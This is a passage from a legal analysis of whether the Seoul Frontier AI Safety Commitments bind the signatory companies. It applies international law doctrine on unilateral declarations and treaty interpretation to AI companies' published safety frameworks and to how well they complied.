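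In 2006 the International Law Commission summarized the cases in ten Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations by states. Under these principles, a declaration can bind a state if the state makes it publicly and shows that it intends to be bound. The declaration must be clear and specific, and it must come from someone with authority to commit the state. The state may make it orally or in writing and may address it to the whole international community. To assess its effect, a judge considers its content, the circumstances and the reactions of others, and reads an obligation narrowly if its scope is in doubt. A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily.

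| Condition | Do the Seoul Commitments meet it? |
|---|---|
| Made publicly | Yes, at an international summit |
| Made by someone with authority | Probably. The text names companies and not the officers who approved it, but the official list had lost no signatory by June 2026 |
| Clear and specific | In part. The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit had a definite content and date. The promise not to deploy a model above a threshold depends on a threshold that the company sets for itself |
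| Shows a will to be legally bound | Doubtful. "Undertake" and "commit" support it, while "voluntary" and the circumstances of the announcement count against it |

The Seoul text does much better here than it does as an agreement. If a foreign minister had promised at the summit that the country would publish a certain document by 10 February 2025, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the promise was binding. That argument is harder to make for the pledge on thresholds, because when a company signed in May 2024 without having set a threshold, nobody could have worked out which models the pledge would stop. The pledge became more specific once a company published a framework with definite thresholds, and a judge might then read the two documents together. For a company that published a vague framework, or none, paragraph IV is still closer to a promise to make a promise.

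The condition about intention decides the matter, and the reasoning in the Mali case can support either side. In their dealings with governments, the companies resemble Mali. They regularly sign enforceable contracts with public bodies, and could have signed one at Seoul if they had wanted to be legally answerable to the British or Korean government. But they made the promises mainly to the public, and a company cannot sign an agreement with the public any more than France could with the whole world. On that view, a declaration was the natural method, and the lack of a contract is weaker evidence that the companies did not intend to be bound.

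The word "voluntary" outweighs that argument. French officials attached no such word to their announcements, but the Seoul companies put it in the sentence that introduces all of their promises. A company also has more ways than a state to make a public promise enforceable, such as giving a formal undertaking to a regulator. The Seoul text probably would not bind a state as a unilateral declaration either, though a reasonable lawyer could disagree on this point, at least about the promise to publish.

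### How firm the finding is

The Seoul Commitments are therefore not legally binding under international law. They would probably fail both tests even if states had made them, so the fact that companies made them is not the main reason. The conclusion is firmer under the test for agreements, where the wording, the circumstances and the lack of any treaty-like clause all support it. Under the test for declarations, it depends largely on how much weight one gives to the word "voluntary".

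Evidence from the negotiations could change the assessment. If drafts showed that a government had proposed a disclaimer of legal force and the companies had removed it, the word "voluntary" would look much less decisive. If records showed that the companies had refused a binding text, there would be no serious argument that the pledge was binding. Messages between the companies and the two governments would be stronger evidence than a company's internal legal advice, since the Court gave no weight to what Bahrain's minister had privately intended.

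A single signatory could also change its legal position without the other nineteen. Suppose a chief executive, with the board's authority, announced that the company considered itself legally obliged not to release any model above a stated, measurable threshold. The statement would meet every condition in the 2006 principles except the requirement that it come from a state. It would be much harder to dismiss as a voluntary commitment, but anyone asking a court to enforce it would still need a basis in national law.

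Signing a contract would be a simpler way to make a pledge binding. The International Law Commission's drafting committee added the words "under international law" to its definition of non-binding agreements because a text that is not binding between states may still have binding effects in a national legal system. If a company repeated its Seoul pledge in a contract with a government, the pledge could become enforceable in national courts without any change to the Seoul text.

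## How to read a pledge's words in good faith

The Seoul Commitments have no legal force, but to judge whether a company kept them, we must first work out what it promised. International lawyers interpret treaties using Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention. Article 31 contains the general rule, and Article 32 allows supplementary evidence, such as drafting history. The International Court of Justice regards the general rule as customary international law and applies it even to treaties much older than the Convention.

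### From ordinary meaning to drafting history

Under Article 31(1), a reader must interpret a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

The ordinary meaning is what an informed reader would normally take the words to mean. Judges sometimes begin with a dictionary. In *Oil Platforms* (1996), a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice consulted three dictionaries before finding that "commerce" covers more than buying and selling. A term has a special meaning only if the parties intended one. The Seoul text defines "frontier AI", for example, so a reader should use that definition.

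Context is mainly the rest of the document. Under Article 31(2), as reproduced in Villiger's *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2009), it includes the preamble and annexes, as well as some related documents that the parties made or accepted when they concluded the treaty. Anyone interpreting paragraph IV of the Seoul text, the promise not to deploy a model that is too risky, therefore has to read it with paragraph II, on setting thresholds, and with the definitions at the end.

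A text's object and purpose is its overall aim, which helps a reader choose between meanings that the words allow. At Seoul the companies agreed to decide in advance which severe risks would be intolerable, to keep their models below that level and to let outsiders see how they were doing it. They also affirmed that they would develop and deploy frontier models to help with the world's greatest challenges. A reading would defeat the text's purpose if it prevented the release of every advanced model or could never prevent the release of any.

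Good faith applies at every step and rules out meanings that the words technically allow but that the company could not have admitted to when it made the promise. For example, a company that put its safety framework online for an hour on deadline day would have "published" it in a sense, but no honest reader would accept that meaning of the word.

Last, Article 32 lets a reader use drafting history and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31. A reader may also use them to settle the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. For the Seoul text, the circumstances are easier to find than the drafts. When the summit closed, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that leading developers who had not yet done so "will also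 now publish safety frameworks" on how they would measure the risks of their models. This supports reading the promise to publish as a promise to explain how the company measures risk, but a government's summary cannot add to what the companies agreed.

Lawyers have long disagreed about this order. At the conference that negotiated the Convention, the American delegate Myres McDougal proposed giving drafting history the same weight as the text, because words can be hard to understand apart from the circumstances in which people chose them. The conference rejected the proposal. In practice the steps are less separate than the two articles suggest, since the drafts may well influence a judge who consults them only to "confirm" a reading. Gardiner's *The General Rule* opens by describing interpretation as progressive encirclement, in which the reader keeps returning to the words, context and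 purpose until one meaning fits best. Pellet, in *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention*, quotes Lord McNair's remark that no part of treaty law causes writers "more trepidation" than interpretation.

### Giving every clause an effect

A 1955 treaty between France and Libya recognised the frontiers that resulted from a list of earlier agreements. Libya later disputed its border with Chad, a former French territory, arguing that the treaty confirmed only frontiers that already existed and that none existed in the south. The International Court of Justice (1994) rejected this reading because it would have made some of the listed agreements pointless. The Court called effectiveness, the principle that a reader should give each provision some effect, a fundamental principle of interpretation.

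The context supported the same result. Another article of the treaty referred to Libyan territory "as defined in Article 3", and a companion agreement regulated caravan traffic on both sides of "the frontier". The Court did not think it needed the drafting history, but it used the minutes as confirmation, since they showed that the French ambassador had refused to conclude a treaty without an agreement on frontiers.

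The principle of effectiveness has limits. After the Second World War, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania refused to appoint members to the commissions meant to resolve disputes under their peace treaties, which made the dispute clauses useless. In 1950 the Court nevertheless advised that the UN Secretary-General could not complete the commissions without those states' appointees, because the Court's task was to interpret the treaties, not revise them.

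A general statement does not always create a duty. The *Oil Platforms* case began after US warships destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty whose first article declares that there shall be "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship" between the two countries. Iran argued that the article would have no effect unless it imposed a real obligation, while the United States called it a "statement of aspiration". The Court noted that the rest of the treaty dealt with matters such as trade, investment and consuls, and concluded that the first article stated an objective. That objective could help a judge interpret the other articles but could not support a claim by itself. Iran's case went ahead under a more specific article on freedom of commerce, which the Court read broadly because destroying goods intended for export could make that freedom illusory.

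This distinction is useful for reading the Seoul text, in which the companies undertake to develop and deploy their models "responsibly, in accordance with the following voluntary commitments". A critic cannot treat "responsibly" as a separate duty and find a breach whenever a company does something rash, because the numbered paragraphs set out what the word means. The word still helps readers interpret unclear phrases in those paragraphs, as do the headings, one of which describes companies as managing risks "effectively".

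### Words whose meaning can grow

A treaty of 1858 gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it *con objetos de comercio*. Nicaragua argued that this right covered only the transport of goods, while Costa Rica argued that it also covered carrying tourists. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice held that the right did cover tourists. It reasoned that the parties must have known the meaning of a generic term like "commerce" could change. Because the treaty also had no end date, the Court presumed that they intended the meaning to evolve.

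According to Bjorge's *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), this technique was already familiar from human rights treaties but less evident in general international law. An obvious objection, explained in Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ’s Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009), is that the Court decided the case by the modern meaning of "commerce" regardless of what the negotiators had understood by it, yet justified this by presuming something about their intentions. Judge Leonid Skotnikov preferred to base the same result on the two countries' later conduct.

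The Seoul Commitments set a fixed deadline for publishing a framework, but they have no end date and contain several generic terms, whose meaning can change over time. The most important is "severe risks", which a company could not reasonably limit to the dangers experts were discussing in May 2024, because the text is about models that did not yet exist. "Frontier" changes by definition, since it depends on the most advanced models at any given time. "Current best practices" is harder to interpret. It could mean the practices of May 2024, but paragraph V commits the companies to take account of "emerging best practice", which makes the evolving meaning more likely.

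### Narrow readings, and which rules suit a company

In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, the Court called for a restrictive interpretation of statements by which a state limits its own freedom of action. Principle 7 of the International Law Commission's 2006 Guiding Principles also calls for restrictive interpretation when the scope of an obligation is in doubt, and it gives most weight to the declaration's wording.

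Nicaragua argued that Costa Rica's treaty right of navigation should be read narrowly because it limited Nicaraguan sovereignty. The International Court of Justice replied that judges should not presume such limits, but that this was no reason to read an agreed limit narrowly from the start.

Writers will therefore interpret the Seoul text differently depending on what they think it is. Someone who sees twenty separate declarations will apply Principle 7 and resolve doubts in favour of the companies. If the text is more like an agreement, Article 31 applies by analogy and neither side gets the benefit of the doubt. A contract lawyer may want to interpret ambiguities against the drafter, but two governments announced the Seoul text and it is not clear who wrote which words. That rule suits the safety frameworks better, because each company wrote its own.

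The Article 31 approach fits the Seoul text best. One argument for reading declarations narrowly is that states are sovereign, but companies are not. Another is that someone who receives nothing in return should not owe more than they clearly offered. This has some force for companies too, but they did get something from their promises. When The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that companies had fallen short of their Seoul commitments, it complained of firms "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. A company that accepted credit for a demanding promise has a weak case for interpreting it narrowly later. The Guiding Principles' requirement of clear and specific terms is still a useful warning against reading in duties that a critic wishes were there.

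A judge can avoid favouring either side by finding the narrowest and widest honest readings of each clause. A reading is honest if the words allow it, if it leaves the clause with some effect and if the company could have stated it openly at Seoul. A company has broken its pledge if it fails even the narrowest honest reading, and has kept it if it satisfies the widest. If it satisfies the narrowest but not the widest, the verdict depends on how the judge interprets the words, and the judge should explain that interpretation.

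| Seoul clause | Narrowest honest reading | Widest honest reading |
|---|---|---|
| "publishing a safety framework" by the Paris summit | By the summit, the company has made public a document, perhaps a provisional one, that explains how it manages severe risks from its frontier models | By the summit, the company has a finished policy in force for all its frontier models, covering everything in paragraphs I to IV |
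| Thresholds whose breach it "should be possible to assess" | The company can tell from its own evidence whether a model has crossed a line that it fixed in advance | An informed outsider can check the answer using published criteria and test results |
| No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep risks "below the thresholds" | The company stops if its own honest assessment puts a model above a threshold it had already set, and no available mitigation brings the risk down | The company stops training, internal use and release whenever the risk is in fact above a level that reasonable outsiders would consider intolerable |

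### Publishing a safety framework

In February 2025, xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, released an eight-page document marked "Draft" on every page. Its file name is dated 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. A copy that METR cited in March has a file name dated 20 February, which would be too late. But *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that The Midas Project expected a final version by 10 May. xAI had planned an update within three months, so this points to a release on 10 February.

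The word "draft" does not settle whether xAI kept its promise. The Seoul text does not require a final policy, and it provides for companies' approaches to evolve. On a narrow reading, a company meets the clause if it publishes a provisional framework and applies it to its models. Based on the draft, METR's *Common Elements* (2025) included xAI among twelve companies with published policies, although METR was collecting policies, not ruling on compliance.

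The draft's scope is a more serious problem. xAI expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development". The company released Grok 3 a week after the summit opened, so that model must already have been in development. At Seoul the signatories undertook to develop and deploy their models responsibly and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. xAI's draft cannot demonstrate this, because it would exclude every model the company had built or was building.

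The better reading is that xAI published something on time, but not what it had promised. A defender of xAI could reply that the words "by publishing" make publication itself the demonstration, so any recognisable framework is enough. The grammar allows this, but a company could then keep the promise with a document about nothing it was doing, and the words about demonstrating would have no effect. The Court rejected Libya's argument for much the same reason.

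On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) issued a version without the draft label or the limit to future models. It meets the narrowest reading, but it came more than six months late and after the release of Grok 4. Missing the May date, by contrast, did not breach the Seoul text, which sets no deadline in May. xAI had written only that it "planned" to update the draft by then.

### Thresholds that someone can assess

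The sentence about assessing thresholds is in the closing definitions and doesn't specify who should be able to assess them. Paragraph II commits the company itself to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Paragraph VIII calls on companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging their adherence, which would be strange wording if outsiders had to be able to repeat every test. The text therefore doesn't support the widest reading.

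But the sentence has to add something to paragraph II, or it would have no effect. Its most natural reading is that the threshold must be definite enough for two competent people with the same evidence to reach the same answer. Paragraph II also commits companies to monitor "how close" a model is to a breach, which requires some kind of scale. The scale need not be numerical, since the definitions allow a company to base thresholds on factors such as capabilities, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

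xAI's frameworks show how much this matters. In the February draft, most of the thresholds are the letter X followed by a percentage sign, with a possible figure in brackets. The company intended to choose the real thresholds for malicious use in a later version. Nobody could have assessed a breach, so the draft fails the narrowest reading here as well.

By August, xAI had set two numerical limits for deploying a model. A model qualified only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. Both limits can be assessed, although outsiders could not easily repeat the biology and chemistry test because xAI uses an internal set of questions. They are not necessarily good limits, since a model could lie in almost half of the MASK cases and still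 qualify.

xAI (2025) kept both figures in its version of 30 December, but the version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 has no numerical thresholds. Under it, the company reviews "risk tiers", applies "appropriate safety margins" and makes an overall judgement about whether the risks are acceptable. If xAI has precise tiers in an internal document, it may still be able to assess a breach. Paragraph II, however, commits it to "set out" its thresholds. After publishing them for ten months, xAI could hardly rely on the exceptions in paragraph VII for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. On the published wording alone, the June 2026 framework does not meet the commitment on thresholds.

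### The promise to stop

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise in the Seoul text, but each company sets its own thresholds, so a cynic could say the promise will never stop anything.

The wording limits a company's freedom to choose its thresholds. Paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds, so a company has to set them before it knows whether a model will cross them. Raising a threshold because a finished model has crossed it would make the promise meaningless, even if the company announced the change. Paragraph II adds that thresholds should mark the point at which severe risks become intolerable, and that they should align with relevant international agreements to which the company's home government is a party. An American company could hardly set a threshold that tolerated substantial help with building biological weapons, because the United States is a party to the convention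 banning them. Within these limits, a company has a great deal of room. If it chooses a lenient threshold, explains the choice and stays below the threshold, it has kept this promise, even if the threshold is unwise.

Two sentences in paragraph IV differ in whether they mention the company's own assessment, and this may matter. Companies will have processes to continue with a model only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. The promise to stop applies if mitigations "cannot be applied" to keep the risk down, with no mention of the company's assessment. International judges have given weight to differences of this kind. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s, the Court noted that a treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's security, not measures that the party considered necessary. The Court could therefore review the claim of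 necessity itself. In *Oil Platforms*, it saw no reason to change its interpretation of an identical clause.

On this argument, a company that carelessly or conveniently underestimates a risk could break its promise to stop even if its own assessment favoured release. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the drafters may have left out words they thought obvious. Even if the pledge leaves every decision to the company, good faith still limits how it decides. In a 2008 case, France was allowed to refuse Djibouti's request for judicial assistance if it considered that helping would harm its own essential interests. The Court held that France had to exercise this discretion in good faith, and found that it had broken a separate duty to give reasons for its refusal. Good faith requires an AI company, at a minimum, to make a genuine assessment using evidence that it has not selected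 to get the answer it wants.

xAI's August 2025 framework raises a further difficulty, since the company could release a model whose expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The Seoul text has no exception for benefits. If xAI meant that commercial or scientific gains could justify exceeding a threshold, the framework would conflict with paragraph IV on any honest reading. Its example is more defensible. A model with dangerous cyber abilities might do more for defenders than for attackers if only trusted parties could use it, and so reduce the number of catastrophes. A company may define its thresholds by overall risk, and such a release could then stay below them. The framework's general wording is much broader than the example.

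The word "deploy" is also ambiguous. It could mean only releasing a model to customers, or it could include use inside the company. The wider reading is better because the text refers to risks "across the AI lifecycle" and mentions unreleased models, and xAI's own draft referred to "broad internal or external deployment". In its June 2026 framework, xAI undertakes to proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. That is a clearer commitment to stop than the company had made in August, but it now depends on an unexplained standard of acceptability.

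### What "as appropriate" leaves to the company

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs. It gives companies discretion, but only over the matters it qualifies.

| Where it appears | What the company may decide | What good faith rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph I, on assessing risk before and during training | Which training runs need an assessment, and when | Deciding that no training run will ever need one |
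| Paragraph I, on considering the results of evaluations | Which internal and external results are relevant | Ignoring a relevant result because it is unfavourable |
| Paragraph II, on input from home governments about thresholds | Whether and how to involve its government | Using the phrase to avoid consulting any trusted actor |
| Paragraph VII, on sharing information too sensitive to publish | What to share, and with which trusted actors | Withholding everything from everyone without a reason |

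The entry for paragraph II depends on what "as appropriate" qualifies. Under that paragraph, companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". The phrase most naturally applies only to the governments, so a company that consults nobody has not done what the sentence recommends. xAI developed its biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which is probably enough for that threshold.

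The places where the text omits "as appropriate" also matter. One sentence applies the phrase to the duty to assess a model before and during training, but not to the duty to assess it before deployment. Paragraph IV doesn't use the phrase at all. A company that treats the whole text as a list of things to do when convenient ignores these differences.

The word "should" also gives companies flexibility. The text introduces the numbered commitments with "will" but uses "should" for many of their details, including the sentence about being able to assess a breach. A company that departs from a "should" for a good reason, and explains that reason, has a better defence than one that departs from a "will".

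### What interpretation cannot supply

When the Court rejected Libya's argument, it quoted a 1923 opinion of its predecessor, under which judges must apply a clear clause as it stands, "without considering whether other provisions might with advantage have been ...". The same rule applies to the Seoul text. A reader can conclude that a company must have a threshold and that the threshold must be definite, but no method of interpretation can determine the right percentage.

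Many criticisms of safety frameworks therefore do not show that a company breached its pledge. Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from established risk management standards, including those used in aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score badly on those criteria and still satisfy everything in the Seoul text.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The Seoul signatories did not promise numerical thresholds, and the words "if at all" in paragraph VIII show that they did not promise audits. But in paragraph VI they did commit to assigning roles and responsibilities for carrying out the earlier paragraphs, so a company in which nobody has clear responsibility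 for stopping a dangerous model has not done what it promised.

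## Using later conduct as evidence of what was promised

At least three Seoul signatories have published policies that let them relax their safeguards if a rival does not match them, and eight had published no safety framework by December 2025. A defender of the companies could argue that this conduct shows what they had understood the Seoul Commitments to mean, while a critic would call it a series of broken promises. International lawyers face the same choice when a state applies a treaty in a way its wording does not obviously allow, and they have rules on how much later conduct can prove.

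### When practice shows an agreed meaning

Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires readers to consider two kinds of later evidence, together with the context. Subparagraph (a) covers any later agreement between the parties about how to interpret or apply the treaty. Subparagraph (b) covers subsequent practice, meaning what the parties later do under the treaty, but only if that practice "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". Practice is harder to use than an agreement because readers must infer from behaviour what the parties thought they had promised.

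In 2018 the International Law Commission completed thirteen conclusions on using later agreements and conduct to interpret treaties. The UN General Assembly took note of them in a resolution, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), which includes them as an annex. Under conclusion 10, the parties must share an understanding of what the treaty means, and must know of and accept that understanding. The understanding need not be legally binding, but similar behaviour alone is not enough. Conclusion 6 excludes cases in which the parties only made a practical arrangement or agreed not to apply the treaty for a while, because they have then taken no position on its meaning.

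A party's silence may count as acceptance, but only "when the circumstances call for some reaction". The International Court of Justice treated silence this way in its 1962 judgment on the temple of Preah Vihear, which both Cambodia and Thailand claimed. In 1908 the French authorities had sent the Siamese government a map that put the temple on the Cambodian side. Siam, now Thailand, asked for more copies and raised no objection for decades. The Court held that Siam had accepted the map, although Thailand argued that its border line did not follow the watershed named in the treaty.

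The weight of the evidence depends on how clear and specific it is and, for practice, on whether and how the parties repeat it. Conclusion 7 adds a presumption that parties who apply a treaty in a certain way mean to interpret it, not to amend it. Their practice can narrow or widen the range of possible readings, including any discretion the treaty gives them. But states have not generally recognised that practice alone can change a treaty.

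Lawyers call agreed practice an "authentic" means of interpretation because it comes from the parties themselves. The International Law Commission (2018) explained in its commentary that such practice is not necessarily conclusive. A reader must weigh it together with the treaty's words, context and purpose.

### An island in the Chobe

An 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany placed part of the boundary between their African territories in the "centre of the main channel" of the river Chobe. The river splits around an island that Namibia calls Kasikili and Botswana calls Sedudu, and the treaty did not specify which channel was the main one. If the main channel was the northern one, the island belonged to Botswana. As evidence, both countries cited about a century of conduct by the governments that had ruled the area.

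The International Court of Justice's *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999) shows how hard it is to prove agreement from conduct. In 1912 a British police captain reported that Britain should claim the northern channel as the main one. The Court did not count his report as subsequent practice, because Germany apparently never saw it and Britain never acted on it. An AI company's unpublished memo on what it promised at Seoul would have the same weakness as evidence.

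In 1948 two officials, one from each side of the river, concluded that the northern channel was the main one. They also recorded that people from the Namibian side had used the island since at least 1907 without objection. Their governments could not settle the matter, so in 1951 the local officials made a "gentlemen's agreement" to differ on the law and leave the use of the island as it was. The Court took these exchanges as evidence that the two sides had not agreed. After an exchange of fire in 1984, Botswana and South Africa, which then controlled Namibia, sent a joint survey team. It also identified the northern channel as the main one, and Botswana asked South Africa to accept the findings. South Africa apparently never replied, and later suggested negotiations. The Court found that the two governments had agreed only to send the experts.

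Namibia also pointed out that the Masubia people had farmed the island openly for many years. The Court required proof that the authorities on the Masubia's side had linked this farming to a belief that the boundary ran through the southern channel, and that the authorities across the river had known this and accepted it as confirming the boundary. Namibia could prove neither. Botswana's predecessors had tolerated the farming at least partly because it seemed unrelated to the treaty.

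Botswana won by eleven votes to four, mainly on the ordinary meaning of "main channel". The Court also used the surveys of 1912, 1948 and 1985, which had all identified the northern channel as the main one. Nobody had disputed this at the time. The Court treated the findings as undisputed facts, though not as agreed practice, and they supported the reading it had already reached from the words.

### Resolutions that Japan did not support

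The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Despite a moratorium on commercial whaling, Japan issued such permits for an Antarctic programme that aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year. Australia sued, and New Zealand joined in support. Both argued that the exception allowed killing only where other research methods would not work. They cited resolutions and guidelines of the International Whaling Commission, in which every party to the convention has a seat. Australia described these as later agreement and practice under Article 31(3).

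The International Court of Justice disagreed in *Whaling in the Antarctic*. It found that many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not establish an agreement that included Japan. Other texts had passed by consensus, but they only asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible and did not forbid killing where such methods existed.

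The resolutions still mattered. The International Court of Justice (2014) accepted that a non-binding recommendation may be relevant to interpretation if the parties adopted it unanimously or by consensus. Japan also had a duty to cooperate with the whaling commission, so it had to give due regard to the commission's recommendations. Japan lost by twelve votes to four because the design and conduct of its programme were not reasonable in relation to its stated research aims.

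If the ruling were applied to the Seoul commitments, signatories could not be required to publish numerical thresholds just because most others had. Nor would a more careful company have promised any less because most others' thresholds were vague.

### What one company's conduct can prove

Conduct that not all parties share can still serve as supplementary evidence under Article 32, though the Commission's commentary gives it less weight. It is most persuasive against the party that engaged in it. In a 1950 opinion on South West Africa, now Namibia, the Court relied on South Africa's own earlier declarations that it would keep administering the territory under its League of Nations mandate. The Court reasoned that a party's interpretation has considerable value as evidence when it recognises the party's own obligations. A company that has publicly described a measure as something the Seoul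 commitments require will find it hard to deny later that they require it. A company's statement that the commitments require very little proves much less, because the company benefits from that reading.

Under conclusion 5, the acts of non-state bodies are not practice under a treaty, but they can help a reader assess what the parties did. For Seoul, the companies take the place of the parties, and the outsiders are METR, The Midas Project and journalists, whose reports are good evidence of which companies published what. Those reports cannot settle the meaning of the text, and a company does not accept a watchdog's interpretation by ignoring it. Conclusion 13 has a similar rule for states that do not respond to the views of expert bodies set up under a treaty.

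Article 31(3)(b) is also an imperfect fit for the Seoul Commitments because the parties to a treaty normally make promises to each other. Their shared practice therefore includes the consent of everyone to whom they owe performance. A lenient practice shared by all twenty Seoul companies would lack the public's consent. A judge should treat such a practice as evidence of what the companies understood the commitments to mean, not as an authentic interpretation.

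### Telling a reading from a breach

Sometimes a practice that seems to contradict a text becomes the accepted reading of it. The UN Charter requires most decisions of the Security Council to have the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. In the ordinary sense of those words, a permanent member that abstains has not concurred. But from the Council's early years, its members accepted that a resolution could pass when a permanent member abstained. South Africa relied on the Charter's wording to challenge a resolution on which two permanent members had abstained, but the Court advised in 1971 that UN members had generally accepted the practice.

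To decide whether conduct interprets a commitment or violates it, lawyers consider, among other things, whether the party acted openly and gave a reason based on the text. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice observed that a state which appears to break a customary rule, but defends itself by relying on an exception within the rule, confirms the rule instead of weakening it. A company that explains why its conduct fits its pledge likewise concedes that the pledge applies, and gives others an argument to check. If the company conceals its conduct instead, that suggests it doubted its own reading of the pledge.

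The weight of later conduct as evidence also depends on whether those entitled to object knew of it, and whether they accepted it or protested. General practice is stronger evidence than an isolated act if the parties acted for a common reason. The further a practice departs from the wording, the more open, accepted and general it must be, and the practice of abstention in the Security Council was all three.

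Google's treatment of a Gemini update shows why an open explanation does not settle the matter. Its safety framework promises new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson, asked about new risk evaluations, said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

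Outsiders can test this reading, although Google gave it in reply to a journalist's question, and it is not a strong one. The framework refers to performance as well as capabilities, and the score on a reasoning test had more than doubled, although a higher score does not prove that a model is more dangerous. Whether that counts as a material increase cannot depend only on what Google thinks. In judging Japan's whaling permits, the Court likewise refused to let the meaning of scientific research depend simply on Japan's perception.

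### Eight companies without a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve signatories with published frameworks in December 2025 and named six that had published none: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The remaining two had done less than they promised. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but published no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The March 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still refers to twelve published frameworks, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, presented at a conference in June 2026, again counts eight signatories without one.

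Eight of the twenty signatories, a large minority, did not publish, but this does not show that the companies understood publication to be optional. Twelve signatories did publish, which would be unlikely if nobody had thought it necessary. The four companies that joined late had only three days until the deadline, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, appear on METR's list of published frameworks. Critics have also protested the missing frameworks.

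Some of the eight companies could argue that the pledge covers only frontier models and that they have none. Inflection AI would have a plausible case, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before Seoul. But a company that relies on this argument needs to make it publicly, so that others can check whether its models fall outside the definition. IBM and Samsung can at least point to a document, which a judge can compare with the words "focused on severe risks". A company that published no document and gave no explanation has offered no interpretation to assess, so its failure to publish is a breach.

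Newer frameworks are becoming weaker evidence of what the signatories thought they were promising at Seoul. California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks of five companies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Conduct counts as practice under a treaty only if the party is applying that treaty. Similarly, if a company publishes a framework because a statute requires it, the publication may not be evidence of what the company voluntarily promised, even if the framework also satisfies the Seoul text.

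### Whether "develop or deploy" means both

A lenient reader could argue that the promise in paragraph IV "not to develop or deploy" an excessively risky model requires a company to be ready to stop only one of these activities. In December 2025, METR listed which frameworks contained conditions for halting development and which contained conditions for halting deployment. Combining the two lists gives the following results.

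| Conditions in the published framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| For halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| For halting deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| For halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| For halting neither | Cohere |
| No framework for severe risks | 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

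Six companies covered both activities and five covered only one, so the practice does not establish whether one is enough or both are required. The frameworks have also moved in both directions since then. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, while xAI's framework of June 2026 covers development as well as use. Without a stable practice, a judge has to go back to the wording, which favours the stricter reading, just as someone who promises not to smoke or drink has to give up both.

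All such counts need caution because the policies change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight versions of Anthropic's policy issued after the Seoul summit, five of them in 2026. A clause that stays in through many versions is better evidence of what a company thinks it promised than a clause that appears in only one.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

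Other companies have written comparable clauses. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little risk. It also committed to acknowledging the overall danger and pressing the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser. The company said that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. METR's excerpts show that Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's model would arguably no longer be unique.

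These clauses rely on an ambiguity in the Seoul text. The thresholds in paragraph II concern the severe risks "posed by a model or system", which could mean either the total danger of what the model can do or the danger it adds to a world that already contains other models. On the added-risk reading, a rival's reckless release can reduce the risk posed by the next model. OpenAI's clause fits that reading fairly well, because it applies only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. The weakness is that several companies could each add a little risk and together add a great deal.

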